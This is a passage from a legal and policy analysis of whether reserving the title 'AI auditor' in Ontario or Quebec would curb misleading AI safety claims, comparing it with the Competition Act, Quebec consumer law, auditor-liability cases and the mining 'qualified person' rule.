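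| A firm without credentialed staff advertises "AI safety audits" | Lawful | Breach |
| An institute without credentialed staff publishes findings and uses no title | Lawful | Lawful, unless it also offers audits to others |
| A developer reports its own tests | Lawful | Lawful |
| A credentialed auditor does a narrow test and the developer overclaims | Lawful | Lawful |
| An AI system runs the evaluation | Lawful | Lawful for a developer testing its own model, but a breach if a company offers the service and no certified individual leads it |

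Both clauses can stop a small operator from using a reserved title without holding it, but developers make most of the safety claims that matter, and neither clause stops them from exaggerating.

These results assume that everyone works in the province, which makes both laws look stronger than they would be. Ontario's planner law covers only people who use a title "in Ontario", and the model clauses don't mention territory. METR and Anthropic are both American. If an evaluator in California signs a report as an AI auditor and a bank in Toronto reads it online, a court might have to decide where she used the title. Even if the court chose Ontario, the regulator would struggle to enforce an order against her. A drafter should at least state that the law covers reports prepared for clients in the province.

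### A signature and an advertisement

Suppose a man in Toronto with no credential tests a company's chatbot for harmful medical advice, finds none, and signs his report as an "AI safety auditor". He is an individual using a title, so the only question under the Ontario-style clause is whether people could reasonably confuse that title with "AI auditor". FSRA treats a title as too close to "Financial Planner" if it adds a word in the middle. A regulator that took the same approach would find a breach, and a tribunal would probably agree.

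If the AI law copied Ontario's enforcement powers, the regulator could order him to stop using the title and to remedy his past use of it, perhaps by reissuing the report without it. But the order would not cover the quality of the test, so he could sign the same report as an "AI safety tester" without correcting any mistakes in it.

In Quebec, the signature would be lawful if the list of similar titles left out "AI safety auditor". The man could still be in breach if his website offered AI audits, but a signature on a finished report describes past work and is not obviously an offer. The simplest solution is to copy the planners' rule that bans the main words of a title even when other words come between them.

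If a firm with no credentialed staff advertises "AI safety audits", the Ontario-style clause doesn't apply, because it restricts the titles individuals use and the firm is advertising a service. If one of the firm's engineers signs as an "AI auditor", the engineer is in breach, but the advertisement is still lawful.

The regulator might have some power over the firm, though. Under section 12 of Ontario's planner law, the planners' regulator can propose an order against any "person or entity" whose conduct might reasonably be expected to lead to a breach. With the same power, an AI regulator could probably order the firm to stop printing "AI Auditor" on the business cards of staff who lack the credential, but it could not order the firm to stop selling audits.

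The Quebec-style clause does prohibit the advertisement. It applies to any person, including a firm, and this firm has neither a certificate nor a certified individual to lead the work. Changing "audits" to "evaluations" wouldn't help the firm, because the clause defines an audit as examining a system against stated criteria and reporting the results. This is the clearest advantage of the Quebec version.

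The firm could get around the clause in two ways. It could hire one certified person and name her as the leader of every audit, since the clause doesn't require her to do any particular amount of the work. Or it could drop the criteria and sell "exploratory testing" with no pass mark. The client would then get a vaguer report, and it would be harder to show that a later announcement went beyond the findings.

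### An institute that uses no title

METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 is close to the third case. METR had access to the model and some information from Anthropic. It recorded its observations on September 23 and published them on November 9. It concluded that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. It based this mainly on what Anthropic had told it and on a task about training a small language model quickly. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely.

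If an institute in Ontario published the same findings without calling anyone an auditor, the Ontario-style clause would not apply. This is good, because a law that made such work harder would leave the public with less evidence.

Publishing findings is also lawful under the Quebec-style clause, because it bans offering audits, not doing them. But to test a model before its release, an institute usually has to arrange access with the developer. If the institute's website invites developers to submit models for testing, it may be offering audits, and the clause makes no exception for unpaid work. The institute would then need a certificate, or a certified individual to lead each audit.

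The institute could reply that it explores what a model can do rather than judging the model against stated criteria. This defense might work, but it would give institutes a reason to keep their criteria vague. It would be better to limit the ban to people who offer audits for payment. Someone without a credential could then offer free audits to win other business, but this seems less harmful than discouraging independent research.

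### Anthropic's judgment on biology

Anthropic's November 2026 judgment on biological weapons is an example of the fourth case, in which a developer reports its own tests. The judgment is about Mythos 5.2, which organisations doing biomedical research can apply to use, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Anthropic's September system card sets out two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. Anthropic finds it hard to be sure whether its models have reached that level, so it treats recent ones as if they had and applies the matching protections. A model reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists to develop a new weapon.

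Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz quotes the system card's evidence, which includes an exercise with 32 participants. Half worked on a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, and half on one about rare earths. Twenty-seven of the 32 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5.

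Other results suggested the opposite. No report scored more than three out of ten for feasibility, and the model still often made errors of judgment, such as overestimating how new an idea was. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision but asked what result would have led to a different one. He also doubted that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

Anthropic weighed these results itself. In June, it had admitted that its decision on CB-2 for an earlier model, Mythos 5, was "a much less clear judgment" than before. Anthropic also writes the thresholds, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the recent changes to its policy.

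Neither clause covers the published conclusion. The Ontario version restricts the titles that individuals use, but Anthropic is a company and "we have determined" is not a title. Under the Quebec version, Anthropic is a person, and its tests probably fit the definition of an AI audit because it examined a system against a stated threshold and reported the result. The clause still doesn't apply, because Anthropic examined its own model and did not offer audits to anyone. This would be true even if it called the tests an audit, as it does with its automated behavioral audit.

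Giving Anthropic's biologists a credential would change little. The law would require something of them only if they signed as AI auditors. The Ontario-style clause would then make them name their employer, which readers of a system card already know. The credential might improve some of the tests, but it would not determine how much evidence is enough or make that decision easier for outsiders to check. METR's evaluation would not help outsiders check it either, because it covered AI research and not biology.

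### A careful trial and a careless announcement

In the fifth case, a credentialed evaluator does the work well, and the developer then exaggerates the result. A real experiment shows how easily this could happen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models helped beginners with laboratory work similar to the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

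The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading AI models, while the other 76 people could use only the internet. Participants worked alone in a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They had goals but no instructions for reaching them. The people who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

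The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The p-value was 0.759, so the trial gave no evidence that the models helped.

The models may still have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they combined all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the models might have reduced people's chances or more than doubled them.

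The range is wide partly because so few people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete them. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial supports a claim such as "access to mid-2025 AI models did not significantly increase the share of novices who completed three core laboratory tasks". But a trial this small could easily have missed a useful effect, and some of the other results suggest there was one, so it does not support the claim that "AI gives novices no real help in the laboratory".

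The trial also doesn't support the claim that "today's AI models cannot help anyone make a dangerous virus". The participants used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, which are now well over a year old. They were novices, so the trial is more relevant to Anthropic's CB-1 threshold than to CB-2, which concerns well-resourced teams. They also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry out the whole process. Hong and colleagues warned against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. The models had no safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, so the trial can't show how well classifiers work.

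Suppose an AI auditor in Ontario or Quebec ran this trial for a developer and reported it just as carefully, and the developer then announced that "an independent AI auditor found that our models cannot help anyone make a dangerous virus". Nobody would have breached either clause. The auditor holds the credential, and the developer has not claimed the title for itself or offered an audit. It has only used the title to describe her, and that part of the announcement is true.

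The disclosures in the Ontario-style clause don't help much here, because the developer doesn't have to repeat them when it mentions the auditor. A drafter could require anyone who cites an AI auditor in a public claim to include the disclosures and link to the full report. That would be worth doing, although the rule would then regulate claims as well as the title.

### When software runs the evaluation

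Developers already use AI models for some of this work. Anthropic's August risk report includes a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment", in which Anthropic's own model reviews the company's reasoning about misaligned AI. The Ontario-style clause would not apply to this review, because a model is not an individual.

A company in Ontario could sell a program called "AI Auditor". Someone running it would need the credential only if they called themselves an AI auditor or something similar. A drafter could ban the title as a product name, but the clause would have to apply to companies as well as individuals.

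In Quebec, a developer could use an AI system to test its own models, because the developer would not be offering audits to others. A company that sold automated audits would need a certified individual to lead each one. The meaning of "lead" is unclear when software runs thousands of simulated conversations and writes the report. The rule would add nothing if the individual only had to start the software. The regulation should at least require the individual to approve the test design, examine a sample of the results and check that the conclusion follows from them.

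### How much a better reviewer could help

These cases show what the clauses allow, but not how much a credential could improve the claims that reviewers do check. A calculation can give a rough idea, though all its numbers are invented because nobody has measured how often credentialed and uncredentialed AI reviewers make mistakes.

Suppose developers prepare 100 safety claims, of which 70 are sound and 30 go further than the evidence allows. Developers publish only the claims that a reviewer passes. All reviewers pass 95% of the sound claims, or 66.5. Reviewers without a credential also pass 70% of the unsound claims, or 21, so 76% of the 87.5 claims they pass are sound.

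Credentialed reviewers are stricter and pass only 40% of the unsound claims, or 12. They pass 78.5 claims in total, of which 85% are sound. In this example, the credential cuts the number of unsound claims that reach the public from 21 to 12.

The result depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that the credential makes reviewers stricter. If it tests only definitions and laws, its holders might approve 70% of unsound claims, as other reviewers do. A practical exam would help show how often holders approve unsound claims.

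The second assumption is that the developer accepts the reviewer's answer. Suppose instead that the developer can ask three credentialed reviewers, who judge independently, and publish the claim if any of them passes it. The chance that all three reject an unsound claim is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so at least one passes it about 78% of the time. About 23.5 of the 30 unsound claims then get through. Almost all the sound claims also pass, so the share of published claims that are sound falls to about 75%.

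| Reviewers (invented numbers) | Sound claims passed | Unsound claims passed | Share of passed claims that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One without the credential | 66.5 | 21 | 76% |
| One with the credential | 66.5 | 12 | 85% |
| Any of three with the credential | 70 | 23.5 | 75% |
| Any of three without the credential | 70 | 29.2 | 71% |

With three tries, the credentialed reviewers do slightly worse than a single reviewer without a credential. The credential still helps, but most of its benefit is lost. If developers can choose among reviewers whether or not the reviewers are credentialed, the right comparison is between the last two rows, where the credential raises the figure from 71% to 75%.

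Under a title law, the developer can also take a claim that one credentialed reviewer has rejected to someone without the credential, who may lawfully do the same work under another name. On these numbers, about 74% of the published claims would then be sound. The developer couldn't truthfully say that an AI auditor had approved the claim, but many readers wouldn't notice the difference between an auditor and an "independent expert".

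Real reviewers would not be completely independent. If they had all learned the same methods, they would often make the same mistakes, so a second or third try would help the developer less. If they always agreed, the figure would stay at 85%. But some disagreement is likely. In the September system card, two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third scored its help at zero.

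Developers have some choice over who tests their models before release. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic had excluded the UK AI Security Institute from pre-release testing for the first time. The report doesn't show that Anthropic was looking for an easier reviewer, and the company's system card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on the institute's testing. Whatever Anthropic's reason, a title law would not have affected the decision.

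### The best case for a title

The usual argument for a reserved title, as in FSRA's *Financial Professional Title Protection in Ontario*, is that it guarantees supervision, a complaints process and a minimum level of education. A title for AI auditors could offer more if the credentialing bodies wrote strict rules and other people used them.

The professional duties could matter most. A code of conduct could require an auditor to publish a short statement of what she did and did not test, and to correct a client that misrepresents her work. In the virus example, she would have to say publicly that her trial covered novices using older models. The developer could still publish its announcement, but journalists would have a correction from the auditor it relied on. This works only if her contract allows her to speak, so the code should prohibit her from signing a contract that prevents it.

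The code could also require her to ask whether the developer had already consulted other auditors, and to contact them before accepting the work. Accountants have similar rules for taking over a company's audit. Such a rule would make it harder for a developer to hide two rejections, as long as the earlier auditors were free to answer. It would not help if the developer hired someone without the title, because the code wouldn't bind that person.

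Discipline could make auditors stricter. In the invented example, suppose the fear of losing the title halved the share of unsound claims they passed, from 40% to 20%. Then 92% of published claims would be sound if the developer could ask only one reviewer, and 83% if it could try up to three. The developer would therefore gain much less from asking several reviewers if they were strict. But the threat is real only if the disciplinary body can see the test records and auditors who lose the title would also lose clients.

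A public register of auditors would help mainly in the first case, by letting a journalist or purchasing department find out that an "AI safety auditor" had no credential.

Registering audits as well would be more useful. Hong and colleagues registered their trial before participants began work, which makes it harder to drop an unwelcome result or change the main measure later. Credentialing bodies could require members to register each audit at the start, with its purpose and criteria. Readers could then see if a developer had begun three audits but published only one. In the invented example, if readers trusted only claims that at least two of the three auditors had passed, about 87% of those claims would be sound. Developers would object that a register could reveal unreleased products, so the entries might have to stay confidential until release.

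Buyers and insurers could do the most, because they can demand things that a title law doesn't. Suppose a hospital network refuses to buy a model until an AI auditor has tested it for the hospitals' uses. The developer's own tests are no longer enough to make the sale, so the fourth case changes too. If the hospitals choose the auditor and receive the full report, the developer can't hire three auditors and show only the best result. An insurer that covers the hospitals against injured patients' claims would have an even stronger reason to want a strict auditor, since it pays if the auditor misses something.

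This works best for ordinary commercial risks, such as bad medical advice, where the buyer or insurer bears some of the cost. It works much less well for the danger that Anthropic's biology thresholds are meant to address. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the victims would be people who had never bought anything from the developer, and a hospital network has little reason to pay for tests to protect them. Small customers of a large developer also have little power to demand anything.

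Large buyers such as hospital networks don't need a reserved title, because they can already require a named credential in the contract and check that the auditor has it. Reserving the title would help smaller buyers who see "AI auditor" on a report and don't check the auditor's credentials, but they are also the least likely to read what the auditor tested.

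## Challenging a misleading safety claim without a title law

Suppose the developer in the virus example tells Canadian customers that an independent AI auditor found its models unable to help anyone make a dangerous virus. Neither model clause prohibits this claim, but other Canadian laws might. Those laws apply to what a business says, whether or not anyone involved has a professional title.

### Claims that need a test first

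The most important of them is the federal Competition Act. In the Government of Canada's current text, section 74.01 prohibits statements to the public that promote a product or "any business interest", directly or indirectly, if they are false or misleading in a material respect. This roughly means that the statement could affect a customer's decision. The section also prohibits claims about a product's performance that are not based on an "adequate and proper test".

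The Competition Bureau, the federal agency that enforces the Act, has to prove that a claim is false or misleading, but under the rule on performance claims, the company has to prove that there was an adequate test. Putting the burden on the company is a big advantage in AI, where outsiders rarely have the access needed to show that a developer is wrong.

A claim that a model's safeguards block dangerous requests is almost certainly about performance. A claim that the model cannot help someone make a virus probably is too, although no Canadian court seems to have ruled on such a claim.

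Section 74.02 applies when a company cites a test. The company must be able to show that the tester had already published the statement or approved it in writing, and that its own version matches what the tester published or approved. In the virus example, the developer's announcement goes much further than the auditor's narrow finding about novices, so it would probably breach section 74.02. The section is the closest thing in Canadian law to a ban on overclaims, and it would do more about this announcement than either model clause. It is weaker if the auditor approves the exaggerated wording, but the ban on misleading claims would still apply.

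Nobody has to prove that a claim deceived anyone or that its audience was in Canada. Enforcing an order against a foreign developer could still be difficult, but a developer that sells to Canadians has more reason to comply than an evaluator in California who signs a report.

### The Chatr case

In 2010, the phone company Rogers advertised that customers of its discount brand, Chatr, would have "fewer dropped calls than new wireless carriers". The Commissioner of Competition, who heads the Bureau, announced a case against Rogers that November, according to Mondaq's *Losing a Battle but Winning the War*. She alleged that the claim was false and that Rogers had not tested it properly.

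An Ontario judge ruled in August 2013 that the Commissioner had not proved the claim false. But he found that Rogers had not adequately tested the claim before launching Chatr in Calgary and Edmonton, or adequately compared its service with that of a rival, Public Mobile, before launching in Toronto and Montreal (Mondaq's *Lessons to Be Learned from the Chatr Wireless Inc and Rogers Communications*). In 2014 the court ordered a penalty of $500,000 for claims that McCarthy Tétrault's *Performance Claims* describes as true but untested in certain cities.

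Rogers could not rely on its engineers' knowledge instead of testing. According to York University's comment on the case, *Canada (Commissioner of Competition) v Chatr Wireless Inc*, a company must test a claim before making it, even if it knows from technical expertise that the claim is true. A developer that announced a model was safe and ran the tests a month later would therefore be in breach even if the model passed.

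The ruling also suggests that a test supports only the comparison it makes. Results for Claude Mythos 5.1 would not automatically support a claim about Mythos 5.2, and a test of a chatbot's safeguards in English might not support a claim about its safeguards in French.

The judge accepted drive tests, which compare networks by making calls from a moving vehicle, because the industry used them universally. According to Blaney McMurtry (2013), he held that a drive test could be adequate and proper despite its flaws. He rejected a comparison based on data from the networks' own switches because the companies collected the data in different ways. A comparison of AI models' safety scores could have the same problem if the developers ran the test with different instructions or time limits.

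### Penalties and private cases

A corporation that breaches these rules can now face a penalty of up to $10 million, or $15 million for a repeat breach. The limit rises to three times the benefit the corporation gained from the claim, if that is more. If a court cannot reasonably calculate the benefit, it can use 3% of the corporation's annual worldwide revenue instead. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, that would be $600 million.

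A court can also order the company to stop making the claim for ten years and to publish a notice about what it did wrong. Disobeying either order is an offence punishable by up to five years in prison, a penalty that Ontario's title law lacks. Customers can get refunds only if the claim was false or misleading, not if it was merely untested. If the company shows that it took due care to avoid the breach, the court can only order it to stop making the claim.

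Evaluators who work for a developer have some protection if they report a misleading claim. The Act prohibits employers from punishing employees or contractors who tell the Commissioner, in good faith and on reasonable grounds, that someone has committed an offence. But a misleading claim is an offence only if the company made it knowingly or recklessly. An evaluator who reports a careless exaggeration might have no protection, and she may not know whether the claim was careless or an offence.

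Until June 20, 2025, only the Commissioner could bring a civil case about deceptive marketing. Others can now ask the Competition Tribunal, a specialist body similar to a court, for permission to bring one (Competition Bureau, 2025). They must show that the case is in the public interest, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Competition Act expanded private enforcement rights now in force*.

The first decision on the public-interest test was the Competition Tribunal's *Martin v Alphabet Inc* (2026), about Google's payments to be the default search engine on Apple devices. The Tribunal said it would consider whether there was a substantial and genuine competition dispute, whether the applicant had a genuine interest in it, and whether the case was a reasonable and effective way to resolve it. It said permission should not be difficult to get with enough evidence, but refused this applicant,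 a video game developer whose own affidavit was just over a page long.

That case was not about marketing, so the Tribunal could adapt the test to fit a misleading safety claim. A research institute that had studied the model would have a good argument that its interest is genuine. A rival developer would have more money and expertise, but the Tribunal has said it will watch for companies that use such cases as a commercial tactic.

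On March 26, 2026, the oil and gas producer Whitecap applied for permission to bring a deceptive marketing case against a supplier of seismic data (Competition Tribunal, *Notice Under Subsection 103.1(5) of the Competition Act*, 2026). Harris (2026), in *First Private Enforcement Sought Under Federal Misleading Advertising Laws*, called it the first substantive private application of this kind. It concerns the supplier's "regular" prices, but it could help settle how the rules apply to claims that one business makes to another, which would benefit hospitals and banks that buy AI systems. When Harris wrote, the Tribunal had received six applications under the public-interest test and had decided none of the cases on the merits.

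### Quebec and the credulous consumer

Quebec's Consumer Protection Act also prohibits false or misleading claims. In the leading case on the Act, Jean-Marc Richard received a mailing from the publisher of *Time* magazine that seemed to announce, in bold capitals, that he had won US$833,337. Smaller print explained that this was true only if he held the winning entry. He returned the form and subscribed to the magazine, but never received a cheque.

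In *Richard v. Time Inc* (2012), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a judge must first describe the general impression that the whole advertisement gives a "credulous and inexperienced" consumer who reads it with ordinary care, and then decide whether that impression is true. The mailing failed this test even though its individual statements were not necessarily false. The Supreme Court rejected the standard used by Quebec's Court of Appeal, which thought a consumer of average intelligence and scepticism would not have believed the mailing.

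This matters for safety claims because many are literally accurate. "METR tested the model before release" is true, but an inexperienced consumer who saw it in an advertisement might think METR had found the model safe. The Quebec law also prohibits businesses from leaving out important facts, and a court might consider it important that METR had not tried to assess the model's alignment.

The general impression also matters under the federal Act, but lawyers disagree about whose impression counts. Banicevic (2016), in *Assessing General Impression Under the Competition Act*, explains that courts had usually considered the average person in the intended audience, and that some commentators thought *Richard* had replaced that person with the credulous consumer. The judge in the Chatr case chose a credulous consumer with little technical experience of wireless service. This choice could decide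 a case about a system card, since an engineer and a first-time chatbot user would understand "consistent with this assessment" quite differently.

Under section 272 of the Quebec law, a person can sue only if they have a consumer contract with the business, saw the misleading statement, and made, changed or carried out the contract because of it. A man in Montreal who subscribed to a chatbot because of an advertisement could qualify, but a hospital could not, nor could a neighbour harmed by the chatbot's advice. Prosecutors can enforce the law even when there is no consumer contract.

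### Suing the evaluator

People who relied on an AI auditor's report may also want compensation from her if she carelessly missed a danger, but Canadian courts have limited such claims against financial auditors.

In *Hercules Managements Ltd. v. Ernst & Young* (1997), investors sued over losses they blamed on audit reports, and the Supreme Court of Canada held that the auditors owed them no duty of care. According to the trial judge's summary in a later case, the reason was that audits exist to help shareholders as a group supervise management, not to help individuals decide what to buy (Shibley Righton). Courts also worry that auditors could otherwise owe unlimited amounts to an unlimited number of people (Lerners, *Auditors' Liability to Third Parties*).

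The later case, *Deloitte v. Livent*, shows that an auditor's liability can depend on the purpose of the work. Livent, a theatre company, sued its auditor for failing to detect fraud by its managers. In 2017 the Supreme Court held the auditor liable for a careless annual audit, because that audit was meant to help shareholders oversee the managers. But the auditor was not liable to Livent for helping with a letter, because the letter was meant to attract investors (Mondaq's *SCC Auditors May Be Liable for Losses Related to Audit Opinions*). The decision cut the damages from $84.75 million to about $40.4 million (McCarthy Tétrault's *The Supreme Court’s Decision in Livent*).

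Suppose a developer hires an AI auditor to help it decide whether to release a medical chatbot. She misses a serious fault, and a hospital that has read her report buys the chatbot and loses money. The hospital probably couldn't recover its loss from her, because she did the work to help the developer make its decision. Its chances would be much better if she had agreed in her contract to write the report for hospitals choosing a chatbot.

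A report can have more than one purpose. In a Quebec case, the failed investment company Castor Holdings had intended its audited statements partly for raising money. Lerners' *Auditors' Liability to Third Parties* (2014) suggests that the *Hercules* approach may widen liability in such cases. An AI auditor who knows that the developer will show her report to buyers therefore takes on more risk than one who reports in confidence. However, Quebec has its own civil law of liability, so *Hercules* and *Livent* may not apply there unchanged.

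This gives evaluators a reason to state a narrow purpose and disclaim every other use. Readers benefit from knowing what the report is for, but a buyer who relies on it for another purpose may have nobody to sue. If the report was careful and only the developer exaggerated, the evaluator has not been negligent.

### A 98% claim and a 53% result

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, recently challenged a software company's false claim about AI performance. The company, Workado, sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI system had written a text. It claimed over 98% accuracy on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to the Federal Register (2025). An FTC official said the tool "did no better than a coin toss". Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Workado Settles with FTC over Alleged Misrepresentations of AI Accuracy*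 (2025) reported that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content.

The FTC proposed an order against Workado in April 2025 and made it final in August. The company must stop advertising the accuracy of its detectors unless it has competent and reliable evidence. It must also keep its test data and tell customers about the settlement, according to CyberScoop. Workado did not formally admit wrongdoing.

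The FTC could make this case without knowing how the tool worked inside or who had built it. The claim was a number that others could check by running texts through the detector. Most claims about catastrophic risk are much harder to check.

Canada does not seem to have a decided case like this one yet. BCF's *Artificial Intelligence or Artificial Claims*, a 2026 guide by a Canadian law firm, explains how the Competition Act and Quebec's consumer law cover exaggerated AI claims, but its enforcement examples are American. In one, the Toronto company Delphia allegedly told investors that it used AI trained on client data to predict markets when it had no such ability. The US securities regulator imposed penalties totalling US$400,000 on Delphia and a San Francisco firm. Canadian securities laws also prohibit misleading investors, so a developer with shareholders in Canada could face a case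 there even if its customers never saw the claim.

### Safety claims that are hard to challenge

The Competition Act covers only public statements that promote a product or a business interest. A system card that a developer publishes with a new model probably qualifies, since it reassures customers. A confidential report to a government is not public, and an academic paper may not promote anything.

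Governments may be outside the Act too. In *Competition Bureau decision gives Carney government a free pass to greenwash* (2026), the NDP objected that the Bureau had refused to investigate its complaint about federal environmental advertising. The NDP took this to mean that the government did not have to follow the rules for companies. If that is right, a public body that overstated the safety of an AI system might also fall outside the Act.

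Predictions about rare disasters are difficult for a different reason. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a million conversations, a developer would need about three million test conversations without a failure. Those conversations would also have to resemble real use, including attempts to make the model fail. No developer can run a similar test for an event that might happen once in the history of a technology.

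Because the developer has to prove that its test was adequate, stating flatly that a model "cannot cause a catastrophe" would be legally risky. A developer can instead say that it judges the risk to be "very low", as Anthropic did about automated research in February 2026. METR's opinion that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim would be useful evidence in a case about such wording. A court would still have to decide whether the claim described the product's performance or was a forecast about the world, and whether the test rule covers forecasts.

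Developers can also make vague claims. "We take biological risks seriously" is almost impossible to disprove, and a developer's lawyers may prefer it to a sentence with numbers. A strict rule on testing could therefore leave the public with fewer exact claims. The general-impression test limits this tactic, because vague words next to a picture of a hospital can still suggest that a product is safe for patients. The test is less useful for a long technical document.

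Delay is the most serious weakness. More than two and a half years passed between the Commissioner's announcement of the Chatr case and the judge's ruling. Anthropic published system cards for three releases between September 1 and November 9, 2026. If a case about a safety claim took as long as Chatr, customers would have moved on to newer models long before the court ruled.

A court can order a company to stop making a claim while the case continues, but only if serious harm is otherwise likely and the balance of convenience favours the order. The company normally gets at least 48 hours' notice. In an emergency, the Commissioner can ask for an order without notice, which lasts up to seven days unless the court extends it. Even an emergency order comes after the claim is published, when businesses may already have bought the model. A refund would also do little for people who fell ill in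 an epidemic that the model had helped to start.

### What a professional standard could add

The Competition Act does not define an "adequate and proper test". In the Chatr case, the judge could look at industry-wide practice, but AI evaluators have no equivalent of the drive test for most dangers. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), Crowell & Moring notes that American standards for evidence of AI performance are also still developing, and expects them to require information about a model's training and testing.

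A professional standard for evaluators could fill part of this gap. For tests of whether a model can write malware, the standard could set a minimum effort that evaluators must make to get the model's best performance, and require them to report every failed attempt and which version they tested. If a developer tested its model for an afternoon and then announced that the model could not write malware, the Bureau could show the court how far the test fell short of the standard. An injured client could use the same standard to argue that an evaluator had been careless.

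The standard would be useful whether or not the province reserved a title, because a court can consider what competent evaluators do, whatever their title. A credentialing body, a standards organisation or a group of research institutes might each be a good choice to write it.

A weak standard could make a misleading claim harder to challenge, because a developer that had followed it would argue that its test was adequate and that it had taken due care, even if most experts thought the method was poor. New York City's impact ratio could have this effect if a company used a good score to advertise a hiring tool as fair. The standard should therefore describe minimum practice and list the claims that a passing result cannot support.

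Leaving the testing standard out of the statute may also be safer, because AI testing methods change quickly and a court can take account of a new one without waiting for Parliament to amend the law. The Competition Act used to require companies to support environmental claims about their business using "an internationally recognized methodology". Parliament removed those words in March 2026 and now requires only "adequate and proper substantiation", according to Gowling WLG's *Environmental Claims and Greenwashing*. The same bill stopped private applicants from challenging these claims for lack of substantiation, though they can still allege that a claim is false or misleading.

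## Requiring a credentialed person for the work or the statement

Competition law mostly applies after a company has published a misleading claim. A legislature could intervene earlier by requiring a qualified person to approve claims before publication, by letting only licensed people evaluate AI, or by making developers pay for an audit. Mining, accounting and hiring already have rules like these.

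### Mining companies and the "qualified person"

In the mid-1990s Bre-X Minerals, a small Calgary company, reported an enormous gold deposit at Busang in Indonesian Borneo. Investors valued the company at about $6 billion at its peak. In 1997 the American mining company Freeport-McMoRan drilled its own holes beside Bre-X's and found almost no gold. A Toronto consultancy, Strathcona Mineral Services, then confirmed that someone had added gold to the rock samples.

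An outside engineering firm, Kilborn, had calculated the size of the deposit, but it worked from Bre-X's samples, so even perfect arithmetic would not have revealed that there was no gold. METR also relied largely on Anthropic's own material when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, although nobody has suggested that Anthropic falsified any of it.

After the fraud, the Toronto Stock Exchange and the Ontario Securities Commission set up a task force, which recommended making a qualified professional responsible for the technical information that mining companies give investors. Canada's securities regulators turned the recommendation into National Instrument 43-101, which they proposed in March 2000 and which took effect on February 1, 2001, according to the Alberta Securities Commission's *Regulatory Instrument Details*.

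Under the rule, a company may publish scientific or technical information about an important mining project only if a "qualified person" prepared it, supervised its preparation or approved it. A qualified person is an engineer or geoscientist with at least five years' experience in the industry, experience relevant to the project, and good standing in a professional association that can discipline its members.

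In June 2025, the Canadian Securities Administrators proposed a full replacement in *Proposed Repeal and Replacement of National Instrument 43-101*. The new version would keep the same structure but cover all of a company's mining projects, including minor ones. It would also count only experience gained after registering as a professional, and ban disclaimers in all technical disclosure.

The existing rule was still current in June 2026, according to the British Columbia Securities Commission's *43-101 Standards of Disclosure for Mineral Projects*. The regulators do not appear to have adopted the replacement since then. The British Columbia Securities Commission (2025) expected to publish a final version in 2026 or 2027. The only newer proposal, the Canadian Securities Administrators' *Proposed Amendments to National Instrument 43-101 Standards of Disclosure for Mineral Projects* (2026),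 would update a cross-reference in one definition.

The section numbers below come from the 2025 text. Section 25 is the most useful for AI. When a company files a technical report, each qualified person responsible for it must sign a statement that she has read the document the report supports, such as a prospectus, and that the document "fairly and accurately represents" her part of the report. The developer in the virus example could not have obtained that signature honestly.

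Other sections deal with the wording of claims. Under Section 7, a company may call something a "feasibility study" only if it meets the mining institute's definition. If a company publishes an economic analysis from an early study, it must say, as prominently as the analysis, that the results may never be realized. Section 10 requires written disclosure to name the qualified person and state her relationship to the company.

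The rule also addresses reliance on data that others collected. Section 11 requires the company to explain how a qualified person verified the data and what she could not verify, and section 21 requires at least one qualified person to visit the site. The regulators want to stop requiring reports from companies that only hold a royalty on someone else's mine, because those companies' qualified persons usually cannot see the owner's data or inspect the property. An AI evaluator without access to the model or the test records would be in much the same position.

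### When the qualified person must be independent

Under section 3, a qualified person is independent if a reasonable person who knew all the facts would see nothing that could interfere with the qualified person's judgment. Companies need an independent qualified person when they first offer shares to the public, when they first report a mineral resource at an important project, and when an estimate at least doubles. An employee can sign many of the other reports.

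Established producers are exempt even from this. A company qualifies if its mines brought in at least $55 million in its latest financial year and $165 million over the last three. This may make sense in mining, where a producer has already shown that it can extract metal. An AI law that copied the exemption would excuse the largest developers, whose claims matter most. Revenue from selling a chatbot doesn't show that a company can judge whether its next model is dangerous.

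PDAC (2025), the association of Canadian prospectors and developers, wants the independence requirement removed altogether. It told the regulators that no other key mining jurisdiction has one and that dropping it would make Canadian companies more competitive. PDAC's members pay for the independent reports, so its position is unsurprising, but other countries' choices show that a qualified-person rule can exist without an independence requirement. The case for independence is stronger for AI, because an in-house evaluator who refuses to sign could delay her own employer's launch.

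### How well qualified persons do the job
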